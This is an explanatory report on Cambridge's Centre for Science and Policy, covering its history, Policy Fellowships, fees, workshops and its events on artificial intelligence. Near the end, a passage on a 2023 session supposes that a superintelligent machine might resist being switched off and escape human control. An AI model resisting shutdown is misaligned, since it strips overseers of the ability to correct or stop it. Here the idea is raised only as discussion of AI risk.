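# The Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge and its work on artificial intelligence

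## Why the centre was founded and what it thinks science advice is

The Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) at the University of Cambridge introduces government officials to researchers who may be able to help with their questions. It opened in 2009 and runs fellowships for officials, workshops on single policy questions and training for researchers. By the start of 2026 more than 700 public and civil servants had taken part in the fellowships, according to Cambridge Network's *New national network 'Evidence Exchange' to enable civil and public servants*. The researchers they meet work in engineering, the natural and social sciences, computing, mathematics, law and philosophy. Artificial intelligence has been one of many subjects at CSaP's events.

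### How Whitehall gets scientific advice

The official advice system was 45 years old when CSaP opened. Harold Wilson, then prime minister, created the post of government chief scientific adviser in 1964. Doubleday and Wilsdon recount this history in *Future Directions for Scientific Advice in Whitehall* (2013), a collection of essays that CSaP helped to produce. They trace much of the system's present shape to the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis of the 1990s, when ministers assured the public that British beef was safe and later had to admit a link to a fatal human disease.

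Dame Angela McLean, the current chief adviser, leads the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which is formally part of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade but works across the UK government's central departments. Its staff co-ordinate the departments' chief scientific advisers and support the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister. In a crisis, they also convene the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE).

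A departmental chief scientific adviser is typically a director or director general, one or two grades below the permanent secretary who runs the department, according to the government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their officials*. These advisers meet weekly. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, counts more than 70 scientific committees and councils that work alongside them on matters from drug misuse to emergencies. *Government and academia* (McAlary, Grama and Sigdel, 2026) reports that every department now has such an adviser, though some are insiders rather than outside appointees and their influence varies.

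The formal routes for science advice take very different lengths of time. Sir John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2008 to 2013, described them in his essay for the 2013 collection. A Foresight project, which looks decades ahead at a topic such as migration or flooding, takes one to two years and draws on several hundred experts. A Blackett review, which Beddington introduced for more pressing problems, often in defence or security, takes three to nine months. In an emergency, SAGE may have only hours or minutes. Beddington thought emergencies were among the easier cases, because ministers want the advice and know what they are asking. Obesity, mental health and flood risk are harder because they involve several departments, outlast governments and have no single moment of decision. CSaP exists mainly for officials who work on such problems and may not yet have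 a question precise enough to put to a committee.

### Adviser, advocate and broker

One Blackett review shows what a formal adviser does. The government asked how it could better detect biological hazards, and a group of epidemiologists, chemists, engineers and others met three times over four months and reported to the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office, the Department of Health and the Cabinet Office. The group was not free to do as it wished, and advisers can be dismissed for what they say in public. In 2009 the home secretary sacked David Nutt, who chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, for airing his views on the relative dangers of ecstasy and horse riding.

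Advocates choose their own cause. The Academy of Social Sciences, for instance, lobbied the government to appoint a chief social scientist, and two of its leaders argued for the post in the 2013 collection.

A knowledge broker connects people who need evidence with people who have it, and does not argue for a policy. When CSaP takes on an official as a Policy Fellow, its staff arrange a series of one-to-one conversations with academics and leave them to talk. McAlary and colleagues call this kind of organisation a "transmission belt", and report that a 2022 mapping exercise found at least 46 university bodies for policy engagement in the UK. Their interviews with more than 30 officials, academics and go-betweens suggested that, as these bodies have multiplied, their overlapping offers have confused the officials they are meant to serve.

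CSaP acts as a broker on the subjects its visitors bring, such as fisheries or AI, but its leaders have expressed many views of their own on how government should take advice.

### From sixteen seminars to a centre

The Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) grew out of the Cambridge University Government Policy Programme, which Sir Gabriel Horn chaired and had founded with Lord Eatwell, Sir Bob Hepple and Sir David King. When King left to become the government's chief scientific adviser in 2000, he was replaced by Lord Rees, the astronomer who later co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The programme ran sixteen one-day seminars, each on a different topic. Scientists briefed senior policy professionals, many of whom had little scientific background, and the group then discussed the issues freely. CSaP dates the programme from 1998 to 2007; a launch notice in Science|Business,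 *Cambridge establishes new centre for science and policy* (2009), puts the end of the seminars in 2006.

In 2008 the Council for Science and Technology published *How Academia and Government Can Work Together*. The council cited the Cambridge seminars as a good example and asked for more work to build capacity on both sides. It found that relations between scientists and policymakers succeed where strong networks exist, but fail more often than they succeed. It urged government to promote such networks and get better at seeking and digesting advice, and it wanted universities to improve too. Robert Doubleday, CSaP's director, recounted this history in a talk in late 2012, which the British Ecological Society wrote up as *CSaP* (2012). By that account, the council's findings were part of the reason the centre was set up. Funders were also starting to tie money to the social and economic effects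 of research, which gave universities a motive of their own.

The centre's launch funding came mostly from private donations. According to the British Ecological Society, it received a donation of £1.25 million, some funds from the university and "a little support" from the research councils. CSaP credits donations from the David Harding Foundation and the Isaac Newton Trust but doesn't give the amounts.

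The university announced the centre in July 2009 with David Cleevely as founding director. His background was in engineering, economics, biotechnology companies and networking organisations. The executive committee included the head of biological sciences, the director of the business school and two mathematicians. They planned interest groups that would meet three or four times a year, a series of workshops and a network of associates. They also planned two fellowships, one to pay Cambridge academics for a year's work on the policy side of their research and another for visiting researchers, industrialists and policymakers.

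### Cleevely's principles, and his buttons

CSaP lists three founding principles. Cleevely wanted the centre to attend to the questions and constraints of policy professionals, to build networks based on mutual understanding, respect and trust, and to be willing to experiment, learn and adapt.

A centre that starts with an official's question cannot also start with a researcher's finding and look for someone in government to take it up. McAlary and colleagues warn that some university outreach still starts with the finding, to raise the profile of a person or an institution. Because the centre stresses trust, a contact list or an emailed briefing is not enough. Campaigning would also make trust harder to build, since officials who expect a pitch are unlikely to describe a half-formed problem. There is some evidence that Cleevely and his colleagues meant what they said about being willing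 to adapt. The 2009 plan gave a prominent place to paying academics to think about policy, but by 2012 the core of the centre's work was a two-year fellowship for people from government and industry.

Cleevely explained his faith in networks in the 2013 collection. He described dropping 1,000 buttons on the floor, then repeatedly picking up two at random, tying them together with thread and dropping them again. At first this produces pairs and small clumps, but then a fairly small number of further ties connects most of the buttons. Cleevely wrote that this change happens when just over 600 buttons have been picked up, and that by about 700 every button is connected to every other. He concluded that anyone building a network should work hard at making pairs and expect little for a while, then a sudden jump in how many people can reach each other.

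The jump is real, but the arithmetic overstates it. In standard random graph theory, a large connected cluster among 1,000 buttons begins to form at about 500 threads. At 700 threads, it holds roughly half the buttons, and about a quarter have no thread at all. Connecting every button takes around 3,500 threads. If networks of officials and academics behaved like buttons, a broker could quickly connect people near the middle but would need several times the effort to reach those at the edge.

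Cleevely knew that people, unlike buttons, seek out those who are already well connected, so a few "super nodes" gather most of the links. He suggested that departments might recruit chief scientific advisers as much for their contacts as for their knowledge. His evidence was thin. The engineer Barnes Wallis wrote a plea for help in the margin of a wartime report on his bouncing bomb, and a well-connected reader got him the resources. Roger Boisjoly warned his superiors in 1985 about the space shuttle's rocket boosters but had nobody else to turn to, and Challenger was lost six months later. Both stories fit the theory, but a sceptic could find others in which a well-placed friend pushed through a bad idea. Cleevely himself qualified the proposal with a "perhaps" and asked for research to test it.

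### Who has run it, and where it sits

Cleevely was founding director from 2008 to 2015 and then chaired CSaP's Advisory Council until June 2018. Chris Tyler served under him as executive director and went on to direct the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which briefs MPs and peers. The Centre for Science and Policy (2012) announced Doubleday as Tyler's successor in July 2012, and he started that September. Doubleday had been CSaP's head of research for a year, and in 2010 he was seconded to GO-Science to work on its links with universities. His doctorate is in geography and science and technology studies, the field that examines how scientific knowledge comes about and gains authority.

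Doubleday is still the centre's executive director, according to a staff list with entries from 2026. The list also includes Nicola Buckley, director for fellowships and networks, and Philip Guildford, director of strategy and operations, who joined in 2023. Buckley also leads the Evidence Exchange, a UK-wide network that the centre has run since February 2026 with £3.75 million from the Economic and Social Research Council. The network is meant to let many more universities offer officials this kind of contact.

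CSaP does not report to any single university department. Its Management Committee, chaired by the chemical engineer John Dennis, meets once a term and reports to the Councils of the Schools, which oversee Cambridge's groups of faculties, and to the university's Research Policy Committee. The Advisory Council meets twice a year to comment on strategy and fundraising. One CSaP web page lists the microbiologist Sharon Peacock as the council's chair, while another lists Bridget Kendall of Peterhouse.

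### The argument of 2013

Sir Mark Walport succeeded Beddington as the government's chief scientific adviser on 1 April 2013. Over the winter, CSaP, the Institute for Government, the Alliance for Useful Evidence, the public-dialogue programme Sciencewise and two research centres at the University of Sussex had held events on what he should do in the job. Those events led to *Future Directions for Scientific Advice in Whitehall*, which had 22 authors and was published in April 2013. Doubleday edited it with James Wilsdon, a professor at Sussex, and their introduction is the fullest statement of the thinking around CSaP at the time.

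Doubleday and Wilsdon criticised a House of Lords committee, which had complained in 2012 that chief scientific advisers had much more influence in some departments than in others. The committee wanted to appoint people of high standing in science, preferably from outside government, and called this standing the "primary and essential characteristic" of the role. Doubleday and Wilsdon thought this put too much emphasis on the individual. Advisers work among in-house analysts, committees, academies, universities and campaign groups, and the two thought that what matters is how well the adviser can translate and combine what all these people know. They had already published a comment in *Nature* in May 2012, titled "Beyond the great and good".

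Geoff Mulgan, then head of the innovation foundation Nesta and a former director of the government's Strategy Unit, made the case most sharply. He has also been a CSaP Policy Fellow. He mocked the "clever chap" theory, which holds that a department improves once it appoints an eminent scientist. Research on how advice gets used, he wrote, finds that the adviser's brilliance and the argument's logic matter less than who gives the advice, how they frame it, when it arrives and how close they are to power, and that demand for advice matters as much as supply. He admitted that this research was patchy, with a few randomised trials in the professions and mostly historical and political studies of advice at the top. The conclusion also suits CSaP, because its business is brokering.

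Beddington agreed that an adviser should be a conduit rather than a lone expert, but he was more satisfied with the government's system for getting science advice. For the first time, every department had a chief scientific adviser. A new professional community of government scientists and engineers had grown to more than 3,500 members. He estimated that over 1,000 outside scientists might be working formally with government at any one time.

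Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, who had worked in the Treasury, Number 10 and the environment department, observed that little of this system reached the people who make decisions. Of the permanent secretaries then running departments, two had degrees in mathematics and one in accountancy; the rest had studied humanities or social sciences, and none had risen through the science profession. Because of spending cuts, some new advisers held lower grades than their predecessors and no longer sat on management boards. But Rutter was wary of measuring influence by formal access. When a campaign group marked down two of the most effective advisers because there was no record of their meetings with the secretary of state, she replied that influential advisers have far too many meetings to record. She also doubted that government has much use for the latest paper, and thought it wants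 someone who has studied an issue for years and can answer in time. CSaP's introductions are meant to provide such people.

Cary Cooper and Stephen Anderson, of the Academy of Social Sciences, wanted social scientists among the government's chief scientific advisers. Paul Wiles, chief scientific adviser at the Home Office and head of the government's social research service, had retired in 2010, and they believed this left the network without a social scientist. They argued that the remaining advisers came from the physical, life and medical sciences and lacked the methods and contacts to use social research well. They cited the English riots of 2011, when a senior social scientist might have helped politicians and police chiefs see more than plain criminality. The dispute is partly about whether economists count as social scientists. GO-Science's review listed four economists among the 22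 advisers, and Beddington described the network as covering the social sciences. Even so, he told MPs that March that a senior challenge from social research was missing.

The editors found the case partly persuasive, but asked whether historians and philosophers would then need chiefs too. They called separate structures for each discipline a clumsy solution that suits academics defending their own field, whereas officials simply want the most relevant expert. This argument applies Cleevely's first principle to the disciplines, and it is convincing about what officials want. It does not fully answer Cooper and Anderson, who complained about who is present when research conflicts with political dogma, because an official's good contacts in a sociology department do not ensure that a sociologist is present.

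Most of the other essays discuss how to get science used, but Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard, now a member of CSaP's Advisory Council, asked who holds the advisers to account. Drawing on three decades of science and technology studies, she argued that advice always contains value judgements about which facts are relevant, which dissenters deserve a hearing and when there is enough knowledge to act. When the public rejects expert advice, the cause is often an unanswered question about responsibility, such as who will monitor a risky technology once it is on sale, rather than public ignorance. She also warned against "transmission-belt models" of using knowledge, because they leave the purposes that knowledge serves largely unquestioned. Thirteen years later, the Institute for Government's researchers used the same image approvingly. Her argument applies to brokers as much as to committees. Choosing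 which six academics an official should meet partly defines the problem, and a private conversation leaves less for critics to examine than a published report does.

Doubleday and Wilsdon closed their introduction with ten items for Walport's to-do list. He should:

- keep up and broaden the network of advisers, and see that departments follow the guidelines on scientific advice, which government had revised after the Nutt affair;
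- present science as a model for a smaller, more open civil service;
- make an honest, evidence-based case for research funding;
- champion every discipline, and rethink job adverts that all but required a fellowship of the Royal Society or the Royal Academy of Engineering;
- work towards one "government evidence service" in place of separate professions for economists, scientists and others;
- be frank about uncertainty in a crisis;
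- choose an agenda, while helping ministers to see their options instead of handing them one answer;
- bring long-term foresight closer to industrial policy;
- build a wider international network of advisers;
- mark the post's fiftieth anniversary in 2014 with a conference on "experimental government", meaning government that tests its policies as it goes.

Some of this exists in 2026, though no evidence links it to the essays. The network of departmental advisers has survived, and GO-Science still has a foresight team. The science and engineering profession, headed by McLean, has its own plan, the *Government Science and Engineering Profession Strategy 2026*. That is good for the profession, but it suggests that the single evidence service has not been created. In July 2026, McAlary and colleagues again found the unevenness that had troubled the Lords in 2012.

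## How the fellowships, workshops and training work

The two-year Policy Fellowship starts with five days in Cambridge, when an official meets up to 30 researchers, mostly one at a time, to discuss questions the official has written. CSaP also runs workshops, training, several smaller fellowships and an annual conference.

### Getting in

CSaP recruits 36 Policy Fellows a year. The scheme is meant for directors and deputy directors in Whitehall, who sit two or three grades below a permanent secretary, and for people of similar rank in devolved governments, councils, charities, international bodies and companies. CSaP's *New Policy Fellows for Lent 2025* (2025) lists, among others, an energy department official working on electric heating, the director of research at the schools inspectorate Ofsted and the head of policy at a research centre for the creative industries.

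Companies have taken part since the first group, which included managers from BP and Pfizer. Whitehall officials had told CSaP that policy discussions would be better with the affected businesses in the room. Fellows from business must ask about public policy, not their employer's commercial interests. Government still supplies most of the Fellows. According to CSaP's *Report on the Policy Fellowships Programme, 2012/13*, 28 of that year's 38 new Fellows and Junior Fellows came from UK departments and agencies. Craig Davies, who joined that year from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, thought this too narrow. *Centre for Science and Policy* (Musa and Burgess, 2019), an evaluation that CSaP and the university commissioned, reports his view that companies and financial regulators make policy too.

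Applicants list their questions and explain how they would use the answers to influence policy. They also name a line manager or budget holder who supports the application and can authorise the fee. A panel of senior academics and policy professionals selects Fellows three times a year. CSaP says that disabled people and people from Black, Asian and minority ethnic backgrounds are under-represented among its Fellows, and encourages them to apply.

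### From questions to meetings

Each Fellow proposes up to six short questions about difficult problems in their work. CSaP asks only that research could in principle answer the questions, even if nobody has done it yet, and that they are broad enough for people in several disciplines to tackle.

CSaP's staff then look for researchers, and prefer to have at least six weeks to do it. They want relevant expertise and a mixture of viewpoints, and can approach any Cambridge department as well as businesses and other universities. Richard Harries, a deputy director in the communities department, asked how government could make better use of numbers and what it should do about social problems that nobody can measure. He met thirty people, including historians, computer scientists, economists, theologians and dramaturges. Ewen McKinnon of the Cabinet Office asked what policymakers should do to support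 wellbeing. He talked to philosophers, housing experts and literature specialists, and said the economists challenged him most. CSaP chose both accounts for its own annual report, so they are better evidence of how the matching works than of how a typical Fellow feels about it.

The five days fall in term time, and most Fellows split them between two visits. A Fellow who wants a conversation kept confidential has to tell the researcher. Afterwards the Fellow writes a one-page summary, the only written work CSaP requires.

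The rest of the two years is much less structured. CSaP's staff meet the Fellow once during the first year and once at the end. On request, they will arrange a sixth day of meetings in Cambridge or at an affiliated institution, of which McAlary and colleagues count five. Fellows can also come to monthly lunches in London, propose joint research, host students on work placements or ask CSaP to convene a workshop. Some return to Cambridge regularly, while others take what they have learned back to their jobs.

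CSaP tells Fellows that academics take part because they want to learn what government needs and to see their work affect decisions. Such work can also count in official assessments of the university's research.

### Who pays

Fellows from government, the wider public sector and charities pay £6,400 plus VAT for the two years, and those from business pay £12,800 plus VAT. A college room and travel within Cambridge cost another £500. For the 2013/14 intake, UK government Fellows paid £1,000, charities £3,000 and companies £8,000. In cash terms, the fee has since risen more than sixfold for Whitehall departments and by 60 per cent for companies.

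The early government rate was subsidised, and CSaP acknowledged that the scheme could not have existed without its donors and the university. Musa and Burgess reported that by 2019 employers' fees provided a significant share of CSaP's income. The university added money from the Higher Education Innovation Fund, which supports universities' work with outside organisations.

Buckley and Oliver (2024), in *Policy to research policy fellowship programmes*, compared 24 schemes in the UK, Europe and North America that bring officials to researchers. Some are secondments of three months to a year. Others, like CSaP's, start with a few days of meetings built around the official's questions. The average cost, for schemes with enough data to calculate it, was £5,000 to £5,500 per Fellow. This is about the same as or less than other ways of connecting academics with policymakers, such as workshops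 and training. Buckley runs CSaP's fellowships and so has an interest in the findings, but Buckley and Oliver acknowledge that little is known about the benefits, as only five of the 24 schemes could supply an evaluation.

Some universities pay the visitor instead. The Government Office for Science's *Directory of exchange schemes from policy to academia* lists a fellowship at Manchester Metropolitan University that offers up to £8,000 towards a placement of 20 to 30 days.

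### How many people, and how many meetings

CSaP elected its first 16 Fellows before July 2011. By the end of the 2012/13 academic year, more than 100 people had taken part: 70 current Policy Fellows, 16 alumni, 4 Junior Fellows and 14 Policy Leaders. Musa and Burgess put the number of Policy Fellows at 360 in September 2019, and Cambridge Network put it at 700 in early 2026. These counts may not all cover the same groups.

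The total number of Policy Fellows elected over the years has grown because the scheme has kept running at about the same size. CSaP elected 35 Fellows in 2012/13 and now takes 36 a year. It had 70 Fellows at any one time then, and its *Policy Fellows* page gives a figure of between 70 and 80 today.

If 700 people had 25 to 30 meetings each, the total would be 17,500 to 21,000. This rough estimate is probably too high, because 30 is a ceiling and the most senior Fellows spend part of their time in group discussions. When the scheme was smaller, CSaP published a count of 14,000 meetings between more than 500 policy professionals and 1,800 researchers, which is at most 28 per professional and nearly eight per researcher. A present total between 14,000 and 20,000 seems reasonable.

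### An illustration: regulating an AI system

The following case is invented. A deputy director in the health department has to decide how to regulate an AI system that reads breast scans and recommends which women a hospital should call back. The official might bring these questions to Cambridge:

- How accurate must the system be before a hospital can use it without a second human reader?
- What should happen to the system's approval when the manufacturer updates the software?
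- Who is responsible if a doctor follows a wrong recommendation, or overrules a right one?
- Will doctors keep checking the system carefully once it is usually right?
- How would a hospital notice that it works less well for some groups of women?

CSaP might start with a statistician, who could say how large a trial would have to be to detect a difference in missed cancers. A computer scientist could explain why a system that does well on one hospital's scanners may do worse on another's. A lawyer would take the question of blame. A psychologist could describe how people's attention changes when they supervise a machine that rarely fails, and an engineer might know how aviation has handled the same problem. Because CSaP favours variety, the official might also meet a philosopher of science, who could ask whether finding more cancers is always an improvement, since some would never have caused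 harm. Researchers from all six fields met Fellows in 2012/13.

The official would go home with several partly conflicting opinions and a list of people to call, but would still have to write the regulation. CSaP's fellowship has no syllabus, so someone who first needs to learn how AI works might do better with a nine-month AI fellowship at Imperial College London, which the Government Office for Science lists for senior officials. It includes four days of in-person training and a research project.

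### The other fellowships

Junior Policy Fellows are officials near the start of their careers, typically in the third or fourth year of the civil service's fast-track scheme. CSaP launched this version in 2012/13.

At the end of the two years, CSaP invites its most active Fellows to become Continuing Fellows. They renew each year, and CSaP offers them one day of one-to-one meetings on three questions, plus two evening events with a college dinner and a discussion. Sixteen people were Continuing Fellows in 2023–24. Two of them, Adam Heathfield of Pfizer and Graham Pendlebury of the Department for Transport, had belonged to the first group of Fellows more than twelve years earlier.

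Policy Leaders Fellows are permanent secretaries, directors general and chief executives, who join by invitation. The group meets in Cambridge once a term. According to CSaP's *What is the Policy Leaders Fellowship?*, the fellowship consists of six days over two years, and members should attend at least two days a year. They also have one-to-one meetings, but spend much of their time in roundtables, on subjects that have included the future of work, conspiracy and democracy, neuroscience and artificial intelligence. Dame Sally Davies, formerly England's chief medical officer, chairs the group. Its alumni include Sir Patrick Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser, and McLean, who succeeded him in that post.

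Two other CSaP fellowships are not specifically for officials. The Horn Fellows, a small group of CSaP supporters who have succeeded in finance, visit Cambridge every year to hear about current research. CSaP's *The Horn Fellowship* dates the group to 2014 and lists machine learning, human genetics, climate change and ageing among its recent topics. The Dowling Policy Fellowship began in 2022 and has at most 16 members, whom CSaP invites for their curiosity and record of leadership. They join for two years and occasionally meet academics in Cambridge. According to CSaP's *The Dowling Policy Fellowship*, one of their aims is to advance policies that support science, innovation and entrepreneurship in the public interest. This aim is closer to advocacy than anything CSaP asks of its Policy Fellows.

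### Workshops and the annual conference

In a fellowship, one official takes several questions to many researchers, who mostly don't hear one another's answers. A Policy Workshop brings officials and researchers together to discuss a single problem. CSaP decides whom to invite and applies the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. An official can then admit that a policy is failing, and two professors can disagree in front of the person who has to choose between their views. The drawback is that outsiders cannot find out whose argument prevailed.

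Fellows requested some of the early workshops, on housing, innovation and ecosystem services. CSaP has worked with departments and public bodies on others, such as a September 2023 workshop with the Department for Transport on cutting carbon emissions from shipping. Most last a few hours or a day, but CSaP's *Past Policy Workshops* lists a two-day meeting in 2018 on how behavioural research could reduce demand for illegal wildlife products. Workshops have also dealt with AI one problem at a time. In July 2023 CSaP held one on robots and AI in uses where a failure could injure people, in support of a University of York research programme.

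The annual conference is a one-day event in London. Anyone can register for a fee, which in 2025 was £170 for most people from government, universities and charities. CSaP sets the programme. The 2025 themes included pandemics, critical minerals, disinformation, housebuilding targets and young people's mental health, according to *Membership News*, a newsletter from BIVDA, the trade association for makers of diagnostic tests. Fellows can use the conference to meet one another, which the five days in Cambridge do not guarantee, and to hear about problems that other departments work on.

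### Training researchers

CSaP also prepares researchers to deal with government. It offers three kinds of professional development: policy internships, professional development workshops and a programme called Evidence Analysis and Decision Making in Policy. Some interns work at CSaP itself, which lists several from 2024 and 2025. Other students go to the organisations where Fellows work. Fellows can host doctoral students or offer work placements to students on Cambridge's master's course in public policy.

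The workshops are shorter, at about four hours for one that Cambridge's Computer Science Department advertised in *CSaP Policy Workshops for Computer Science*. It was scheduled for the afternoon of 9 June 2026, mainly for doctoral students and other early-career researchers. The programme was to include short case studies of computer scientists who had worked with policymakers, advice on strategy, and exercises in planning for policy from the start of a project. An afternoon is only long enough for an introduction, but the training should make researchers more useful to visiting officials.

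### The questions officials do not ask

CSaP describes its approach as led by demand rather than supply, in keeping with its founding principles. A deputy director who chooses the subject of a meeting doesn't need to be persuaded to care about it. But officials cannot ask about a risk that has not occurred to them. In the invented case above, none of the five questions covers what would happen if most hospitals bought the same system and it developed the same fault everywhere, or whether young radiologists who train alongside the system will learn to read a scan without it.

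The way CSaP admits Fellows probably makes this worse. Applicants have to explain how they will apply what they learn, and someone with a budget has to approve several thousand pounds. Both requirements favour problems the department already recognises.

CSaP's choice of researchers partly remedies this. Elizabeth Surkovic, then a deputy director at GO-Science, came with questions about risk and was advised not to stick to them too closely. She talked to several geographers and spent hours with the philosopher Huw Price, who was setting up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. "The more unlikely the link to my questions, the more exciting the conversation," she wrote. Hers is an easy case, though, because anyone who asks Cambridge about risk is likely to hear about risks they had not considered, while an official who asks about shipping emissions may not. McAlary and colleagues also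 warn that officials who rely on familiar contacts keep hearing the same voices, which could easily happen to a Fellow who goes on ringing the same few academics after the five days are over. Days at affiliated universities should help a little.

The group events are a better reply, because the Fellows do not choose the subject. CSaP's *Latest news* records a seminar for Policy Fellows in May 2025 at which a historian discussed sovereignty "from Greenland to Gaza", a topic that few of them had probably listed on their application forms. The Policy Leaders' roundtables matter more, because a permanent secretary who hears about an unfamiliar technology can tell a department to start asking about it. The Horn group's sessions on machine learning help government less, because the group's members come from finance.

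The conference is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Its panels cover subjects outside Fellows' own jobs, but most of the 2025 themes, such as pandemics, net zero and housebuilding, already had ministers' attention. Attendance is also voluntary, apart from the two days a year that CSaP expects of its Policy Leaders. Fellows who come only for their five days won't hear about a risk they had not thought of unless one of the researchers brings it up.

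## What officials and researchers discussed about AI

Between 2014 and 2025, CSaP held at least eleven group sessions on AI or the data science that preceded it. About half dealt with how public services could use the technology. Two included a discussion of whether machines might one day escape human control, and officials did not make up most of either audience.

### Links with Cambridge's risk researchers

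Lord Rees sat on CSaP's Executive Committee from 2008 to 2015. He set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 with Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. CSER studies risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including risks from AI. According to its *About us* page, CSER launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) in 2016 as a ten-year, £10 million centre. Both centres now belong to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

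CSaP's online network includes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's founding executive director, who now runs a joint CSER and CFI programme on the risks and governance of advanced AI. According to his CSaP profile, he has advised the UK government up to ministerial level. A listing alone doesn't show a close tie to CSaP, which also lists doctoral students and technology-transfer managers.

The two centres also worked together directly in June 2021, when they co-hosted a webinar to launch a CSER report on how global risk researchers can work with policymakers. Kliampa (2021) described the webinar in *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*. The panellists, none of whom worked for the British government, were a CSER researcher, the physicist Max Tegmark, a UNESCO official in Peru and a staff member from South Africa's science academy.

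### From big data to malicious AI, 2014 to 2019

CSaP's early sessions were about data. On 3 December 2014 it ran the first of three workshops on data science and policy, with a Cambridge research initiative on big data and the PHG Foundation, a health policy charity. According to Cambridge Network's *Big Data and Policy*, the aim was to find ways to improve public services by linking and analysing large government datasets. Anna Vignoles, an education researcher, chaired the workshop and spoke about linked school records. Other speakers covered climate change and health, and Chris Fleming of GO-Science described how government already used data in its decisions.

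CSaP's publicity for a one-day workshop on the future internet on 2 March 2017 described an internet of drones, of AIs and of the developing world, and of "truth, lies and mixed realities".

Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director, spoke to Policy Fellows and early-career researchers in the spring of 2018. He thought AI could increase people's autonomy, but existing law might not cover the problems it raised. Policymakers would have to reconsider data security and privacy, and work out which decisions a machine could make in place of a person. Imogen Parker of the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, replied that some people would gain from AI while others lost, and called for a well-informed public debate. Brittany Smith, a policy analyst at the AI company DeepMind, expected AI to bring more benefits than people yet recognised. *Artificial intelligence* (Brooks, 2018)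 also reports a suggestion that AI companies should answer to the public rather than to shareholders.

In May 2018 CSaP's Continuing Fellows met to discuss evidence and data science, though much of the meeting was about climate change. Eloise Taysom of the Government Digital Service told them that departments were keen to use AI but struggled to share data because of security, privacy, cost and the boundaries between departments. Haydn Belfield of CSER spoke about malicious uses of AI. According to Van Hove's *How can data science contribute to developing evidence-based policy?* (2018), Belfield expected risks to cybersecurity, "fiscal security" and political security within five years.

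The second of these should almost certainly be physical security. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published that February by Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh and 24 others, divides the threats into digital, physical and political. Physical threats include drone attacks and the hijacking of driverless cars. Van Hove's explanation, that automated systems need better protection from attack, also makes more sense for cars than for taxes. On cybersecurity, Belfield warned that automation would let attackers strike more effectively and on a larger scale. The political danger was that fake content would manipulate voters and destabilise democracies. He argued that officials who knew about these risks early could work on preventing them.

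The annual conference in June 2018 had a panel on data science and AI. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society chaired it, and the panellists were Helen Margetts of Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, Emily Shuckburgh of the British Antarctic Survey and Karen Croxson of the Financial Conduct Authority. The panel thought government could use data to forecast demand for schools and hospitals, test a policy before introducing it, and predict which individuals would end up in care or in the justice system.

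The last of these caused the most difficulty. If a model predicts that a particular child will probably go into care, someone has to decide what to do, and the panel had no answer. The panel also worried that predictable people are easier to exploit, that others could work out whose records were in an anonymous dataset, and that pricing algorithms might learn to collude. *Data science and AI in policy opportunities* (Brooks, 2018) records a call for researchers to publish their models as well as their data, so that others could see why a model made a prediction and how uncertain that prediction was.

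CSER led a panel on extreme risks at the following year's conference, on 26 June 2019. *Extreme Risks* (Parrish, 2019) doesn't mention AI, although the panel was an obvious place to discuss it. The speakers came from GO-Science and the environment department, and their main example was the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. The number of contaminated sites quickly grew to twelve, and little was known about the poison. The international dispute prevented the department from asking its usual outside contacts for advice on decontamination, and the military did the work. Other examples included Fukushima, Chernobyl and the sarin attack on the Tokyo underground. All of these had already happened, which makes them easier to plan for than a technology whose dangers are still in dispute.

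### Two days in 2023

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in 2023 CSaP gave two of its fellowship groups a day on AI. It also held the July workshop on robots in safety-critical uses.

The Horn Fellows, CSaP's supporters from finance, met at Jesus College in July. *Unveiling the future of AI* (McAlary and Price, 2023) describes a morning mostly about medicine and science. Adrian Boyle, president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, thought AI could help interpret scans but warned of overdiagnosis and of solving problems that don't exist. Cecilia Mascolo, a computer scientist, described using recordings of coughs, breathing and voices to detect respiratory disease. Chris Pickard, who looks for new battery materials and superconductors, recalled that machine learning had been too slow to help when his field tried it in the 1990s, but it now speeds up his calculations enormously.

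The last session was about superintelligent machines. William Tunstall-Pedoe, founder of Unlikely AI, argued that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, simply predict the next word. They are biased, make things up and present the results with too much confidence. But their memory is already superhuman, and he noted that companies such as Microsoft saw the beginnings of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in them. People disagree about whether AGI means a machine as capable as a human or a more capable one. He wanted more work on safety and thought AGI could help people around the world. Guy Emerson, a computational linguist, was more concerned with what the systems are for. He argued that they may do nothing well unless their builders choose a goal at the start.

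John Naughton, a historian of technology, asked what life would be like if people built superintelligent machines. He answered that people already live with something similar in corporations, which pursue one overriding objective (shareholder value), can control great wealth and outlive the people who run them. He concluded that democracies should "not tolerate unaccountable power, period". This started an argument about whether corporations have mostly been bad for the world.

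The comparison with corporations is useful because it treats control of AI as a political problem that societies have faced before. But it may be too comforting, because corporations act through people, who can refuse orders or go to the police, and a court can dissolve a company. A superintelligent machine might not depend on human employees and might be able to resist being switched off.

The Dowling Fellows met in November, shortly after the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit. One participant compared the mood in government to the mood in the weeks after the Brexit vote, when everyone expected huge changes but nobody knew how they would end. *Impacts of AI on science and policy* (McAlary, 2023) reports a view that AI would make existing crimes such as fraud much worse, change others such as intellectual property theft, and create dangers nobody could yet identify. Sarah Connolly, the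 science and technology department's director for security and online harms, and Gina Neff, who ran Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, warned that people could use AI around elections to weaken public trust in democracy and government. Belfield had given officials much the same warning five years earlier.

Participants also worried that China and the United States would not talk to each other about AI. This was too pessimistic, since both countries had signed the summit's declaration at the start of the month. Others feared that talk of existential risk would distract from practical work, or that scaremongering would keep the country from benefiting from AI.

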